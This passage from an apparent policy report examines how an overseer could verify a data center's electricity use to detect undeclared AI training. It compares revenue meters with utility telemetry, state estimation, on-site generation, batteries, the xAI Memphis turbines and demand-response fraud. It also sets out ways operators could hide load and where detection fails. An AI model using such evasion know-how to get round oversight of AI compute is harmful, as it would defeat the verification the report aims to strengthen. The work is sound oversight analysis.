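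The operator usually supplies the chip count and cooling data used for comparison, so an operator that falsified its meter could adjust those figures to match. It has much less influence over the weather record, satellite images and the utility's copy of the contract. An overseer could also measure the heat that the cooling system removes, since nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. A measurement accurate to 5 percent, or 10 MW, could reveal the missing 20 MW if the overseer controlled the sensors.

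## Comparing the meter with grid-side telemetry

A balance test needs a second measurement that the data-center operator has not influenced. The utility usually already has such measurements near a large load, because it must monitor how much power each line carries. Grid-side telemetry consists of readings that a utility or grid operator takes on its own equipment and sends to its control center through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. If the revenue meter shows 180 MW while telemetry shows 210 MW on the line feeding the data center, at least one of the readings is wrong.

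However, some of the grid data that reaches the control center comes from customer-supplied equipment, so an overseer has to trace each reading back to its sensor.

### What the utility measures

CenterPoint Energy's *Specification for Remote Telemetry of Interconnections* (2021) lists the data the Houston utility collects from a customer-owned transmission substation: the voltage, the real and reactive power on each line, the power going into each load or large transformer, and whether selected circuit breakers are open or closed. The breaker positions show which lines are in use. A small computer called a remote terminal unit gathers the readings and sends them to the control center.

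Grid-side telemetry arrives much more often than interval data. In ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2021), a committee of the Texas grid operator recommended rules that require utilities to update their telemetry at least every ten seconds, which gives at least 90 readings in a 15-minute billing interval. Each reading carries a code that marks it as valid, entered by hand, calculated, suspect, invalid, or out of date because communications failed.

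Telemetry can also have long gaps. Under the same rules, 92 percent of telemetry points should be available for at least 80 percent of each quarter, so a point could be unavailable for 18 days in a quarter and still comply. A revenue meter that lost its connection for 18 days could usually supply the missing data from its own memory afterwards.

ERCOT's *Section 6* (2026) lets the grid operator require a faster instrument, a phasor measurement unit, at sites with a peak demand of 75 MW or more. The unit records the voltage and current on each phase at least 30 times a second and timestamps each record using a satellite clock. The utility must make sure it is installed, normally within two years. Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second to detect a training run.

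These units store their data on site for only 20 days. An overseer that asked for the records at the end of a 90-day training run would find the first 70 days gone, so it would need to collect them about every two weeks. Unless an automatic alarm checks the stored data, the owner has to check it only every 60 days. The owner then has 90 days to repair a failed unit or send ERCOT a repair plan, so a unit could be out of order for an entire training run without anyone breaking the rules.

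### Why protection transformers are less accurate

CenterPoint Energy's terminal unit may take its readings from panel meters or protective relays. The current transformers that feed relays serve a different purpose from those that feed revenue meters.

In any current transformer, a little of the line's current magnetizes the iron core and never appears in the secondary winding, which causes most of the error. Metering transformers are designed to keep this magnetizing current very small at ordinary line currents. During a short circuit, the core may saturate, meaning it can't be magnetized further, and the secondary current then falls far below its proper value. This does not harm billing, and it protects the meter from a surge.

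A relay, by contrast, has to measure the short circuit to react to it. The common IEEE relay classes allow at most 10 percent error at 20 times the rated current, or 24,000 amperes for the 1200:5 transformer in the earlier example. A core that does not saturate at that current is larger, and its designer accepts more error at ordinary load, up to the 3 percent mentioned earlier. The transducer or panel meter that converts the signal for the terminal unit adds its own error.

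Three percent is an upper limit on the error, and a particular transformer may be much more accurate. ERCOT judges telemetry mainly by whether the readings around a substation balance, and the equipment's owner is responsible for calibrating it. An overseer would therefore have to ask for test results or estimate the error from past data.

### Who owns the sensors

At a new customer-owned substation, CenterPoint Energy installs its own terminal unit in a locked cabinet inside the customer's control building. CenterPoint controls access to the cabinet, and opening the door sets off an alarm at the utility. But the customer supplies the unit's power and the panel meters, transducers, breaker contacts and wiring that feed it. CenterPoint calibrates everything at the start, then maintains the terminal unit and the transducers. The locked cabinet protects readings once they reach the terminal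 unit, but it would not reveal changes to the sensing equipment upstream.

Older substations may have no telemetry. CenterPoint requires the owner of an existing substation without telemetry to accept a terminal unit only when its layout changes significantly or ERCOT orders it. Under the 2021 rules, utilities had to make "reasonable efforts" to get data from new customer-owned substations, but an owner could refuse access. ERCOT would then report the case to the independent market monitor.

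CenterPoint shares most of the terminal unit's data with the customer on request, but not the power flows on its own network or the live readings of the revenue meter. A data-center operator trying to make a false load agree with the surrounding readings would therefore know its own consumption but not the flows it had to match.

Power plants have more control over their telemetry than ordinary customers do. CenterPoint does not require its own terminal unit at a generator and takes readings from the plant's control system. ERCOT gets a plant's output from the owner's market agent, a company that trades and schedules power for the owner. According to ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025), the agent may send a measured or calculated figure, which ERCOT passes to utilities that ask for it. A utility that asks ERCOT for the output of a plant beside a data center could therefore receive the owner's own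 figure from a source that seems independent.

ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026) describes a proposed rule, in committee as of August 2026, that would extend this arrangement. The agent for an owner of more than 10 MW of "non-settled" generation would also have to send real-time data. An overseer would learn something about on-site generation that the revenue meter leaves out, but only from the owner's side.

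| Reading | Who supplies the sensor | Who sends the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Line flow at the utility's own substation | Utility | Utility |
| Load at a customer-owned substation | Customer; utility calibrates it | Utility |
| Output of a power plant | Plant owner | Plant owner or its market agent |

The row for the customer-owned substation describes CenterPoint's practice, and other utilities may differ. The *Real-time Monitoring Data Specification* (2025) from TNMP, another Texas utility, covers only owners and operators of transmission, generation or distribution that are registered with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. It therefore does not cover an ordinary data center.

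NERC is trying to close such gaps. Its May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, reports that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for loads such as AI training. It asks transmission owners to install recorders at these sites or get access to the customer's own. The second option is cheaper but weaker for an overseer, because the customer would own the recorder. NERC asked companies to report on their progress by August 2026, though it cannot penalize them for ignoring the alert's advice.

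### A substation balance

Suppose 310 MW flows into a utility's substation. Other lines carry 100 MW away, and the only remaining connection is to a data center whose revenue meter shows 180 MW. Ignoring small losses, the energy balance gives

gap = 310 − 100 − 180 = 30 MW

Whether 30 MW is a lot depends on the instruments. Say that the two telemetry readings have an uncertainty of 1 percent and the meter 0.5 percent, and treat these as standard deviations, so that about two-thirds of readings fall within them. The uncertainties are then 3.1, 1.0 and 0.9 MW, and if the errors are independent they combine to

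√(3.1² + 1.0² + 0.9²) ≈ 3.4 MW

The gap is almost nine times as large, so ordinary measurement error is not a plausible explanation. The table shows the same calculation for telemetry that is accurate only to 3 percent, and for a gap of 3 MW.

| Uncertainty of telemetry and meter | Combined | 30 MW gap | 3 MW gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.4 MW | 8.9 times the uncertainty | 0.9 times |
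| 3% and 0.5% | 9.8 MW | 3.1 times | 0.3 times |

With the poorer sensors, a 30 MW gap still deserves an investigation, but an operator could plausibly blame the equipment. Neither set of sensors can distinguish a 3 MW gap from measurement error. Even with the better sensors, error alone would produce a gap of 3 MW or more over a third of the time. Three megawatts would run 1,500 chips at 2 kW each.

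Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the inflow, the largest of the three numbers, so a better revenue meter would hardly reduce it. At a busier substation with 1,000 MW flowing in, a 1 percent uncertainty in the inflow would be 10 MW. Measuring the data center's own line where it leaves the substation is better. If that reading is 210 MW and accurate to 1 percent, combining its uncertainty with the revenue meter's 0.9 MW uncertainty gives 2.3 MW, regardless of how much other power passes through the substation.

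Taking more readings does not remove a constant error, so the overseer needs a baseline here too. Commissioning is a natural time to record it, because NERC recommends running the whole facility at full load and at no load where possible. Any gap between the meter and the telemetry when the data center is off comes from the other sensors. The full-load test then shows how much the gap grows with load.

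Telemetry also takes snapshots, whereas a revenue meter adds up energy continuously. In the earlier example, the load swings 30 MW above and below its average once a second, so a sensor that reports power at a single instant could be wrong by the full 30 MW. If the cycle lasted exactly one second and the readings came exactly ten seconds apart, every reading would fall at the same point in the cycle. The average would then stay wrong for as long as the training lasted, and an honest operator could appear to be hiding 30 MW.

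A small drift in frequency prevents this. At 1.01 cycles per second, each reading falls a tenth of a cycle later than the one before, so ten readings cover the whole cycle and their errors cancel. Training runs do drift, and many sensors average over part of a second, which shrinks the swing in their readings. An overseer should still check averages over several hours before treating a gap as real.

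### Fitting the whole grid at once

A substation balance uses the readings around one point. State estimation applies the same reasoning to the whole network by searching for the one set of conditions that best explains all the readings. Engineers write each measurement as

z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of readings and x is the state of the grid, normally the size and timing of the voltage at every bus (a point where lines meet). The function h uses circuit laws to calculate what each instrument should read in that state, and e is the measurement error. Breaker positions are entered before the calculation starts because they determine which lines h includes.

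There are usually more readings than unknowns, so no state fits them all exactly. The estimator picks the one that minimizes

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² ÷ σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the uncertainty of reading i. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate instruments more weight. The difference that remains between a reading and its fitted value is the residual. Engineers divide each residual by its own expected spread to get a normalized residual, and commonly treat a value above 3 as a sign of bad data.

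At the substation, there are three readings and two unknowns, the flow to the other lines and the flow to the data center. The best fit lowers the inflow from 310 to 285 MW but raises the meter reading only from 180 to 182 MW, because the inflow is the least certain reading. All three normalized residuals are 8.9, which clearly indicates an error, but because they are equal, they do not identify which reading is wrong. An analyst who looked only at the fitted load would see a figure very close to the false meter reading.

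Adding the 210 MW reading from the data center's own line changes the result.

| Reading | Measured | Predicted from the other three | Normalized residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 310 MW | 285 MW | 7.5 |
| Other lines | 100 MW | 125 MW | 7.5 |
| Line to the data center | 210 MW | 182 MW | 12.3 |
| Revenue meter | 180 MW | 210 MW | 15.1 |

The meter now has the largest residual. If the analyst removes its reading and repeats the fit, the other three readings agree perfectly. The extra sensor therefore lets the analyst identify the meter as the likely source of the inconsistency, rather than only detect that one exists.

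Grid operators set their own alarms to keep the grid stable and prices correct, not to detect tampering. Under its 2021 rules, ERCOT alerts its control room when the telemetry around a bus fails to balance by more than 5 MW or 5 percent of the largest line's normal rating, whichever is greater. If that line's normal rating were 600 MW, the threshold would be 30 MW. For equipment at 100 kV and above, the estimate and the telemetry may differ by 10 MW or 10 percent of the emergency rating, whichever is greater. On a line with an emergency rating of 300 MW, the 20 MW hidden in the earlier example would fit within that tolerance. An overseer could use the same data with a much tighter threshold, because it has only a few sites to watch and can check more false alarms.

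### Errors that leave no residual

The residual test works only where there are enough readings to check them against each other. If nobody measured the other lines at the substation, the estimator would have only an inflow of 310 MW and a meter reading of 180 MW, and would calculate that the other lines carried the remaining 130 MW. Every residual would be zero, and the data center's missing 30 MW would be recorded as its neighbors' consumption.

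A data center on a dedicated line may be in this position. ERCOT notes that an estimator does not need telemetry at every point, and its rules allow exceptions for substations at the end of a single line if their readings matter little to the estimate or to reliable operation. A 200 MW load would probably matter too much to qualify, but the overseer should check whether the substation has an exception.

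Some of the numbers in an estimate may not be measurements. Boddeti, Obadina and colleagues (2011), who worked at ERCOT, describe how the grid operator uses "pseudo measurements" where it has lost telemetry or cannot install it. Comparing the revenue meter with such a value would be circular if the value came from the customer's past load or declared schedule.

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter, 2009) describes a deeper limit of the test. The test detects readings that contradict each other. If several false readings together match another possible state of the grid, the estimator settles on that state with residuals no larger than before. More precise sensors therefore do not help.

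For the readings to be consistent, the data center's meter, the sensor on its line and the sensor on the substation's inflow would all have to read 30 MW low. The data center's operator might be able to influence the meter, but the other two sensors are in the utility's substation. A sensor at the far end of the incoming line, perhaps owned by another company, would still read about 310 MW. Lowering that reading too would only move the discrepancy to the next substation.

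The missing 30 MW has to show up somewhere in the grid's measurements, unless the discrepancy falls at a point nobody measures or is small enough to pass as measurement error. It could be recorded as another customer's consumption, which that customer would see on a bill, or as reduced output from a power plant, whose owner expects to be paid for it. At $60 per MWh, 30 MW for a year is worth about $15.8 million. A 3 MW discrepancy can pass as measurement error within one substation, so in practice the comparison protects well against large concealment but poorly against small.

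### Insiders and intruders

The argument that one customer cannot reach enough sensors assumes that the readings stay intact once the utility has them. Tang and colleagues explicitly make this assumption for their feeder method. They assume that a thorough security policy protects the utility's SCADA system, while the meters remain exposed.

A utility employee with the right access, or an intruder in the control network, could alter readings without visiting a substation. Many readings pass through the same servers, where that person could in principle change them and keep them consistent. Detecting such tampering therefore depends less on the number of separate sensors than on the number of separate organizations holding the data and separate copies of the readings.

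ERCOT's quality codes offer a little help. Its estimator treats manually entered values as good data, just like measured ones, but the codes still mark them as manual. An overseer that received the codes along with the readings could ask why a line beside a data center had been on manual entry for a week. This check would not expose an intruder who could also change the codes.

Copies outside the utility's control center are more useful. The revenue meter and the phasor measurement unit keep their own records for a few weeks, the grid operator receives the telemetry in real time, and a neighboring utility may have measured the other end of a line. Someone who altered the utility's archive months later would also have to alter the grid operator's archive and any neighbor's to leave no trace. An overseer could add another safeguard by receiving its own live copy and storing it where neither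 the utility nor the operator could change it.

### How the two records differ

The table compares the revenue meter with telemetry from the two most likely places. The accuracy figures are for a 200 MW load and assume a telemetry error of 1 to 3 percent.

| | Revenue meter | Telemetry at the customer's substation | Telemetry at the utility's substation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed to falsify it | Metering equipment, often on the operator's land, or the billing records | Panel meters and wiring on the operator's land | The utility's building or network |
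| Who must be deceived | Utility | Utility and grid operator | Utility, grid operator and perhaps a neighboring utility |
| Typical uncertainty | About 1 MW | 2 to 6 MW | 2 to 6 MW |
| Time between readings | 5 to 60 minutes | 10 seconds or less | 10 seconds or less |
| Legal use | Billing and settlement | Running the grid | Running the grid |

Grid-side telemetry is less accurate than the meter but harder for the data-center operator to access, so it is better suited to checking the meter than replacing it.

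Telemetry also has weaker legal standing. In Texas, only utilities may supply meter data for settlement, according to ERCOT's *Section 10* (2025), and real-time metering by market agents comes under a separate rule. Official rules govern both kinds of data, since changes to ERCOT's protocols need approval from the state's Public Utility Commission (ERCOT, 2024), but the meter reading determines the bill. If telemetry differed from the meter reading, the operator could cite the meter's seals, tests and accuracy class, and argue that the telemetry sensor was built for a relay.

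ERCOT's telemetry rules address that reply. When a reading is inconsistent with those around it, the company that provides it has 30 days to repair the equipment, arrange a repair, or submit an engineering analysis showing that the sensor is within its specification. A gap is therefore a reason to test both instruments. An agreement on AI training could strengthen this rule by stating in advance which sensors count, how accurate they must be, and how large a gap obliges the operator to admit inspectors. Thirty days would be too long, because a third of a 90-day training run would be over by then.

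### Who makes the comparison

A utility can hold a customer's meter data and telemetry for years without anyone noticing that they differ, because billing staff work with the meter's interval data and control-room staff work with telemetry. ERCOT's balance alarm adds up only telemetry, so if a data center's meter read 30 MW low while all the telemetry was correct, the telemetry would balance and the alarm would not sound.

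Some organizations compare meter data with grid-side telemetry. Bonneville Power Administration may check its revenue data against its control system's readings. In its alert, NERC asks companies to verify, once a new site has power, that every party has consistent SCADA data. That check would be useful on the first day, but it covers only telemetry, and NERC does not ask companies to continue it.

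The overseer should therefore name the person or body that makes the comparison, which takes little work. For each billing interval, a program would average the telemetry from the utility's end of the data center's line, subtract the line losses and the known difference between the instruments, and compare the result with the meter reading. With an uncertainty of 2.3 MW, an alarm set at three times that, about 7 MW, would detect the hidden 20 MW on the first day.

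The overseer also needs its own access to the data. The data-center operator can authorize access to its meter readings but not to data on flows in the utility's network, which CenterPoint does not show even to customers. The utility or the grid operator would have to agree to provide the flow data, or the law would have to require it.

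## How records can mislead when the meter is intact

Grid-side telemetry can expose a false meter reading, but it is no help when both records are correct and the load is still larger than they show. A data center's load also depends on what happens behind the revenue meter:

load = grid import + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − export

In the fifth type of falsification, accurate readings mislead. For example, a site that imports 150 MW and generates 100 MW has a load of 250 MW, but its import meter records only 60 percent of that. The other 100 MW would run about 50,000 chips at 2 kW each. A check meter at the far end of the line would match the revenue meter, and every seal would be intact.

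### Generators behind the meter

The gap between a site's metered imports and its actual consumption is largest when its generator also sells power. Suppose a 300 MW gas plant shares a grid connection with a 250 MW data center. The plant supplies the whole load and exports the other 50 MW, so the meter at the connection records no imports. An overseer who saw only the site's bill for imported energy could conclude that the computers were off.

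Few data centers relied on their own power until recently. *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*, an industry analyst's post for theCUBE Research, cites a survey of about 100 operators by Bloom Energy, which makes and sells fuel cells for on-site power. The survey ran from April 2024 to April 2025 and found that 1 percent of facilities made all their power on site and 13 percent made at least some of their primary supply there. Bloom expects those shares to reach 27 and 38 percent by 2030.

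Some governments now push operators to supply their own power. According to theCUBE Research, Ireland's energy regulator decided in December 2025 that new data centers must provide generation or storage equal to their maximum import. Such a site might be able to run at full load while importing nothing. The generation or storage must also bid into the wholesale market, which should leave a record of its output outside the operator's files.

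A meter on each generator closes the gap, as long as somebody other than the operator seals and reads it. The overseer can also make a rougher check from fuel use. A gas turbine that turns 34 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 1,000 million British thermal units (MMBtu) an hour to produce 100 MW. If the overseer knew only that the efficiency was between 30 and 40 percent, the same fuel use would imply an output between 88 and 117 MW. That range is far too wide to check a meter, but the fuel records would easily reveal an undeclared 100 MW plant.

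Backup generators can also make a working data center look as if it has shut down. *Information Is Power*, a paper by Maksimov from the US advocacy group ARI, describes events on the eastern US grid and in Texas in which about 1,500 MW of load disappeared as data centers switched to backup power. In Virginia, a voltage disturbance made 60 data centers switch at once. The grid's meters correctly recorded the drop, but many of the chips may have kept running, so an overseer needs readings from the backup generators too.

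Powering a whole training run with backup generators would be hard to hide. Supplying 20 MW for 90 days takes 43,200 MWh. At a typical 70 gallons of diesel per MWh, the generators would burn about 3 million gallons, which would require three to four tanker truck deliveries a day. Delivery records or a camera at the gate would show the trucks.

### Batteries

A battery charged from the grid changes when a site draws power, but it does not reduce the total energy the site draws. Suppose the 200 MW data center in the earlier example discharges a battery at 20 MW for five hours. The meter shows 180 MW during that time. If the battery returns 85 percent of the energy it takes in, the site must later import about 118 MWh to replace the 100 MWh it used. The monthly total then includes all the energy the computers consumed, plus the battery's losses.

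Batteries are therefore a small problem for an overseer that checks energy totals and a larger one for an overseer that looks for the rhythm of a training run. When the load swings 30 MW above and below its average once a second, the energy in each half-cycle is

30 MW × 1 second ÷ π ≈ 9.5 megajoules

or about 2.7 kWh, a small fraction of what an electric car's battery holds. The storage would have to deliver 30 MW almost instantly, but it would need very little capacity. A meter between the storage and the computers would still see the swing, and a meter on the battery itself would record the opposite swing.

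### More than one connection, neighbor or tenant

A large campus may take its power through several lines, each with its own meter and perhaps its own account. If 120 MW arrives on one line and 80 MW on another, an overseer that received only the first line's account would miss two-fifths of the load. The overseer should add the meter readings interval by interval. Adding the monthly peaks can overstate the campus's peak, because the lines may not peak at the same time.

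It is harder to make sure the list of meters is complete. The utility can list its delivery points by location, which is safer than searching by customer name because different subsidiaries may hold the accounts. Satellite images can help find buildings missing from the list. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centers above about 10 MW, mostly by their cooling equipment, but may fail below that. Operators can also move work between sites, as Maksimov notes, so when the load falls on one campus, it may have moved to another.

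When a data center shares a grid connection with a neighboring power plant, a meter at that connection measures their net import, which can be less than the data center's consumption. theCUBE Research describes a Texas case from July 2026 in which about 525 MW of load sits beside a 265.5 MW wind farm. With the wind farm at full output, a meter at a shared grid connection would show about 260 MW of import. On a windless day it would show about 525 MW, though the computers might be drawing the same power on both days. The state's utility commission required the site to be able to shed the entire load in an emergency, regardless of the generator's size.

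In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale power markets, took a similar step. It found PJM's rules for loads beside power plants unjust because the rates and terms were unclear, according to *Oversight*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. theCUBE Research adds that FERC told PJM to base a key threshold on the size of the load, not the generator's rating. Such rules give grid companies their own reason to know the size of the load separately, which would save an overseer some work.

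Many data centers rent space to several companies. The utility then bills the landlord, and only the landlord's internal meters show what each tenant uses. If one tenant leaves and another adds 6 MW of AI chips in its place, the building's load may not change. An overseer would need the tenants' meter readings and could test them with an energy balance. The tenants' loads, the cooling and the losses should add up to the reading on the landlord's revenue meter. The balance would reveal that a tenant's load had been left out, but not whether the landlord had assigned each load to the right tenant.

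An operator can also falsely describe a load that the meter measured correctly. ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure* points out that utilities can track a site's total load but cannot see what drives it. According to Maksimov, computing equipment takes 60 to 95 percent of a data center's power, which would be 120 to 190 MW at a 200 MW site. Knowing the cooling design would narrow that range, and separate meters on the computing and cooling circuits would nearly eliminate the uncertainty. Even then, power use would be only weak evidence of what the chips were computing.

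| Source of the gap | What the revenue meter shows | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site generation | Import only | A meter on each generator; fuel records |
| Battery | Load at the wrong time | A meter on the battery, or one on the computers' side of it |
| Several delivery points | Part of the load | The utility's list of points, checked on site |
| Power plant sharing the connection | Load minus generation | A separate meter on the load |
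| Many tenants | The whole building | Meters for each tenant, balanced against the total |
| False description | The correct total | Meters on computing and cooling, and checks on the work itself |

### The xAI turbines

A data center can generate a large amount of power on site without its utility's meter recording it. The AI company xAI opened a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in the summer of 2024 and ran gas turbines there before the site had its full grid connection. The dispute that followed was about air pollution permits, not metering.

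In August 2024, environmental groups told the Shelby County Health Department that xAI had nearly 20 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 MW and had apparently not applied for a permit (*Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits*, 2024). By then, the local utility had completed a 50 MW grid supply, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned compilation of documents from the case. If the turbines and the grid supply had both run at full capacity, the grid meter would have recorded about a third of the site's load.

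Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines by April 2025. Local officials said only 15 were operating, but thermal images showed nearly all 35 running, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which represents opponents of the turbines. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, cites a Guardian report that 33 were giving off heat.

Published turbine counts differ partly because some cover the turbines on the site and others cover those in xAI's permit application. The site had 35 turbines at its peak, a number xAI's consultant did not dispute when he explained why they needed no permits. The application covered 15 permanent turbines, and the Memphis Flyer reported that the health department did not consider the temporary ones pertinent to it. Data Center Dynamics wrote in April 2025 that xAI already had permission for 15, but the county did not grant the permit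 until July. ARI's figure of 20 unpermitted turbines may come from subtracting 15 from 35, but all 35 were unpermitted before July 2025.

The count on the day before the permit is less certain. A satellite image from July 1 showed at least 24 turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The opponents' later appeal gives a figure of at least 22, and a table in the compilation lists 26. Both minimums are consistent with 26.

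| Date | Turbines at Memphis | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Nearly 20 on site | Opponents' letter |
| April 2025 | 35 on site | Aerial photographs |
| July 1, 2025 | 22 to 26 on site | Satellite image and appeal |
| July 2, 2025 | 15 permitted | County permit |
| April 2026 | 12 permitted, if approved | County notice |

The last row comes from the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026), which records a request by the permit holder, CTC Property LLC, to reduce the number from 15. A search for xAI's name alone would not find that notice.

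xAI maintained that it had followed the rules. Its consultant said that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. When the county approved the 15 permanent turbines, the company said that their emissions controls would make the plant the lowest emitting of its kind in the country, the television station WREG reported. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, described the 15 as secondary emergency backup. At 16.5 MW each, the rating that xAI's consultant later gave for the same model, they could produce about 248 MW, well above the 150 MW that ARI says the site draws from the grid. An overseer would need to know how often they ran, whatever their label.

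The county accepted that temporary turbines needed no permit. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, a news investigation, reports that this went against longstanding federal policy. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency confirming in January 2026 that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources. By then the county's air pollution board had dismissed the opponents' appeal. According to the compilation, the board accepted xAI's statement that the unpermitted turbines were gone and did not rule on whether they had been legal.

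### A second plant across the state line

xAI's next data center, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its gas plant is in Southaven, Mississippi, on land that a subsidiary called MZX Tech owns. An inspector who looked for generators only within the data center's boundaries would not find it. Here the company did report its turbines to the state regulator, and Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) reproduces much of the correspondence. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents the NAACP against xAI.

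In July 2025 xAI told the regulator that it would bring in portable turbines but did not say how many. The regulator agreed that they were exempt as long as each stayed on a trailer and left within 12 months. By September xAI's consultant was declaring 18 turbines, and aerial photographs on October 31 showed 18. In December the consultant declared nine more, and a satellite image in February 2026 showed 27.

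The declared turbine counts therefore matched the images, but the declared capacity was less consistent. The consultant first put the 18 turbines at 400.5 MW and later gave ratings that add up to at least 354 MW. The 46.5 MW gap is more than twice the load that the operator hid in the earlier example. It may only reflect different ways of rating the same machines, but because ratings can vary this much, an overseer should meter a generator's output instead of relying on its nameplate.

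A thermal image from October 31 showed at least 9 of the 18 turbines running, five of one model and four of another. At the consultant's first ratings, those nine could have produced up to

5 × 16.5 + 4 × 25 = 182.5 MW

The image shows which machines were hot at one moment, so it does not show their actual output or their use over a month. An overseer can still use it to quickly check a declaration that the plant was idle.

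In October 2026 a federal court refused to let the Justice Department end the NAACP's lawsuit, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Later that month Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the suit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that xAI argued it had relied on the state regulator's view. The judge agreed that the regulator had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but ruled that this did not bind the court and that the turbines did not qualify as mobile sources. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

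### Payments for using less

In demand response, a grid operator pays customers to reduce their load when power is scarce. The payment depends on a number that no meter can measure:

reduction = baseline − metered load

Payments for reducing electricity use depend on a baseline, which is an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used, usually based on its recent readings. If the baseline is too high, the customer can be paid for a reduction that never happened, even though its meter is accurate.

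FERC's orders of 2013 describe such a case at paper mills in Maine that had their own generators. FERC's investigators concluded that Rumford Paper had generated less and imported more than usual while the grid operator was setting its baseline for a demand-response program. When the mill resumed normal generation, its imports fell, and it received credit for reducing its load. Rumford settled for a $10 million penalty and returned about $2.8 million. FERC also ordered another mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, to pay $5 million, and ordered a consulting firm that had advised Rumford to pay $7.5 million.

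The meter recorded the mill's imports correctly, so an accuracy test would have found nothing wrong. Records of the generator's output before and during the program showed that the mill's total load had not fallen. A data center with its own turbines could create the same false impression, and an overseer could detect it with the same generator meter that supplies the missing term in the load identity.

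An aggregator, which signs up many customers and collects payments on their behalf, can supply false information without involving a meter. In 2024 FERC accused Ketchup Caddy of registering customers in the Midwest power market without their consent. FERC sought a $25 million penalty and the return of about $500,000. Asking a few of the listed customers would have exposed the scheme.

Data centers are now entering similar arrangements, because a promise to cut load can get them a grid connection sooner. Andrii Garanin, an executive who has built software for this market, argues that such promises still depend too much on trust, since grid operators often don't determine whether a site kept its promise until about 30 days later. He wants operators to provide timestamped, tamper-evident data that outsiders can check in real time. This would protect the readings from later changes, but the data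 would also have to cover the site's own generators. Otherwise, a site that promised to cut 50 MW could start its turbines and show a 50 MW drop at the grid meter without shutting down any chips.

### What operators report about themselves

Most public figures on data-center energy come from the operators, and many are too broad to check. A company's total can include offices, shops and warehouses. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators in which only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity separately. Only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware.

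In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began a voluntary pilot survey that asked 196 operators in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, D.C., area about their energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling. The agency planned a second survey that would also cover generation behind the meter, and its head told senators that the results would help shape a mandatory national survey. When Maksimov wrote in mid-2026, the mandatory survey was only a stated intention, with no proposed rule or dedicated funding.

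The European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report every year to a central database, according to theCUBE Research. That threshold is low enough to include every site that could train a large model. But the operator again supplies the figures, and the public sees totals instead of data for each site.

U.S. utilities must report their annual electricity sales to the Energy Information Administration. These figures come from billing records based on actual meter readings, but utilities total them by customer class, so a data center's use cannot be separated from that of other commercial or industrial customers.

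| | EIA pilot survey | EU scheme | Utility sales reports to the EIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the figure | Operator | Operator | Utility |
| Mandatory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Based on billing meters | Only if the operator uses them | Only if the operator uses them | Yes |
| Could include on-site generation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Identifies the site to the public | No | No | No |

An overseer would learn most by comparing the operator's report with the utility's for the same site. Suppose the operator in the first example reports its full 250 MW load, or 2.19 TWh over a year, while the utility bills it for 1.31 TWh. The 0.88 TWh difference is on-site generation, which should appear on the generator meters. If the operator reports only its imports, the two figures match and the generation stays hidden. The reporting form must therefore cover both total consumption and each source of supply.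 Neither the EIA pilot, as Maksimov describes it, nor the EU reporting requirement includes a routine comparison with the utility's meter data.

NERC may provide another way to get detailed load data. It cannot currently require this data from large customers because they do not have to follow its reliability standards. According to theCUBE Research, by August 2026 NERC was drafting a new category for sites with a connected load of at least 20 MW, including at least 1 MW of computing equipment. The draft would add requirements for how these sites behave on the grid and create an official list of large computing loads.

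### The industry's case for confidentiality

Maksimov reports that few companies publish full figures because they regard the details as proprietary. Their concern is reasonable, since a rival that knew a site's power use could estimate how many chips it held, and monthly changes could reveal when a new hall opened or a large training run began. Operators also have commercial reasons to keep their supply terms private. For example, Amazon and the power company Talen have not published the price in their contract for 1,920 MW from a nuclear plant, according to theCUBE Research.

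ARI proposes that a third party anonymize the data before the EIA publishes them. That would satisfy grid planners, who mostly need to know how such loads behave in general, but it would not help an overseer, which has to connect each reading to a particular site. The operator could instead give the overseer data that identify the site, under a duty of secrecy, much as companies give tax authorities figures that their competitors never see. The operator's concern about disclosure would be harder to address if the overseer included officials from a rival state. An operator might then insist that they read the data on site and take away only the result.

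The AI Now Institute goes further, calling for monthly public reports of each new data center's electricity use and a ban on nondisclosure agreements in utility proceedings. Full publication would reduce operators' commercial privacy, but outsiders can catch things that officials miss. In Memphis, thermal images from a private flight contradicted the official count of 15 working turbines.
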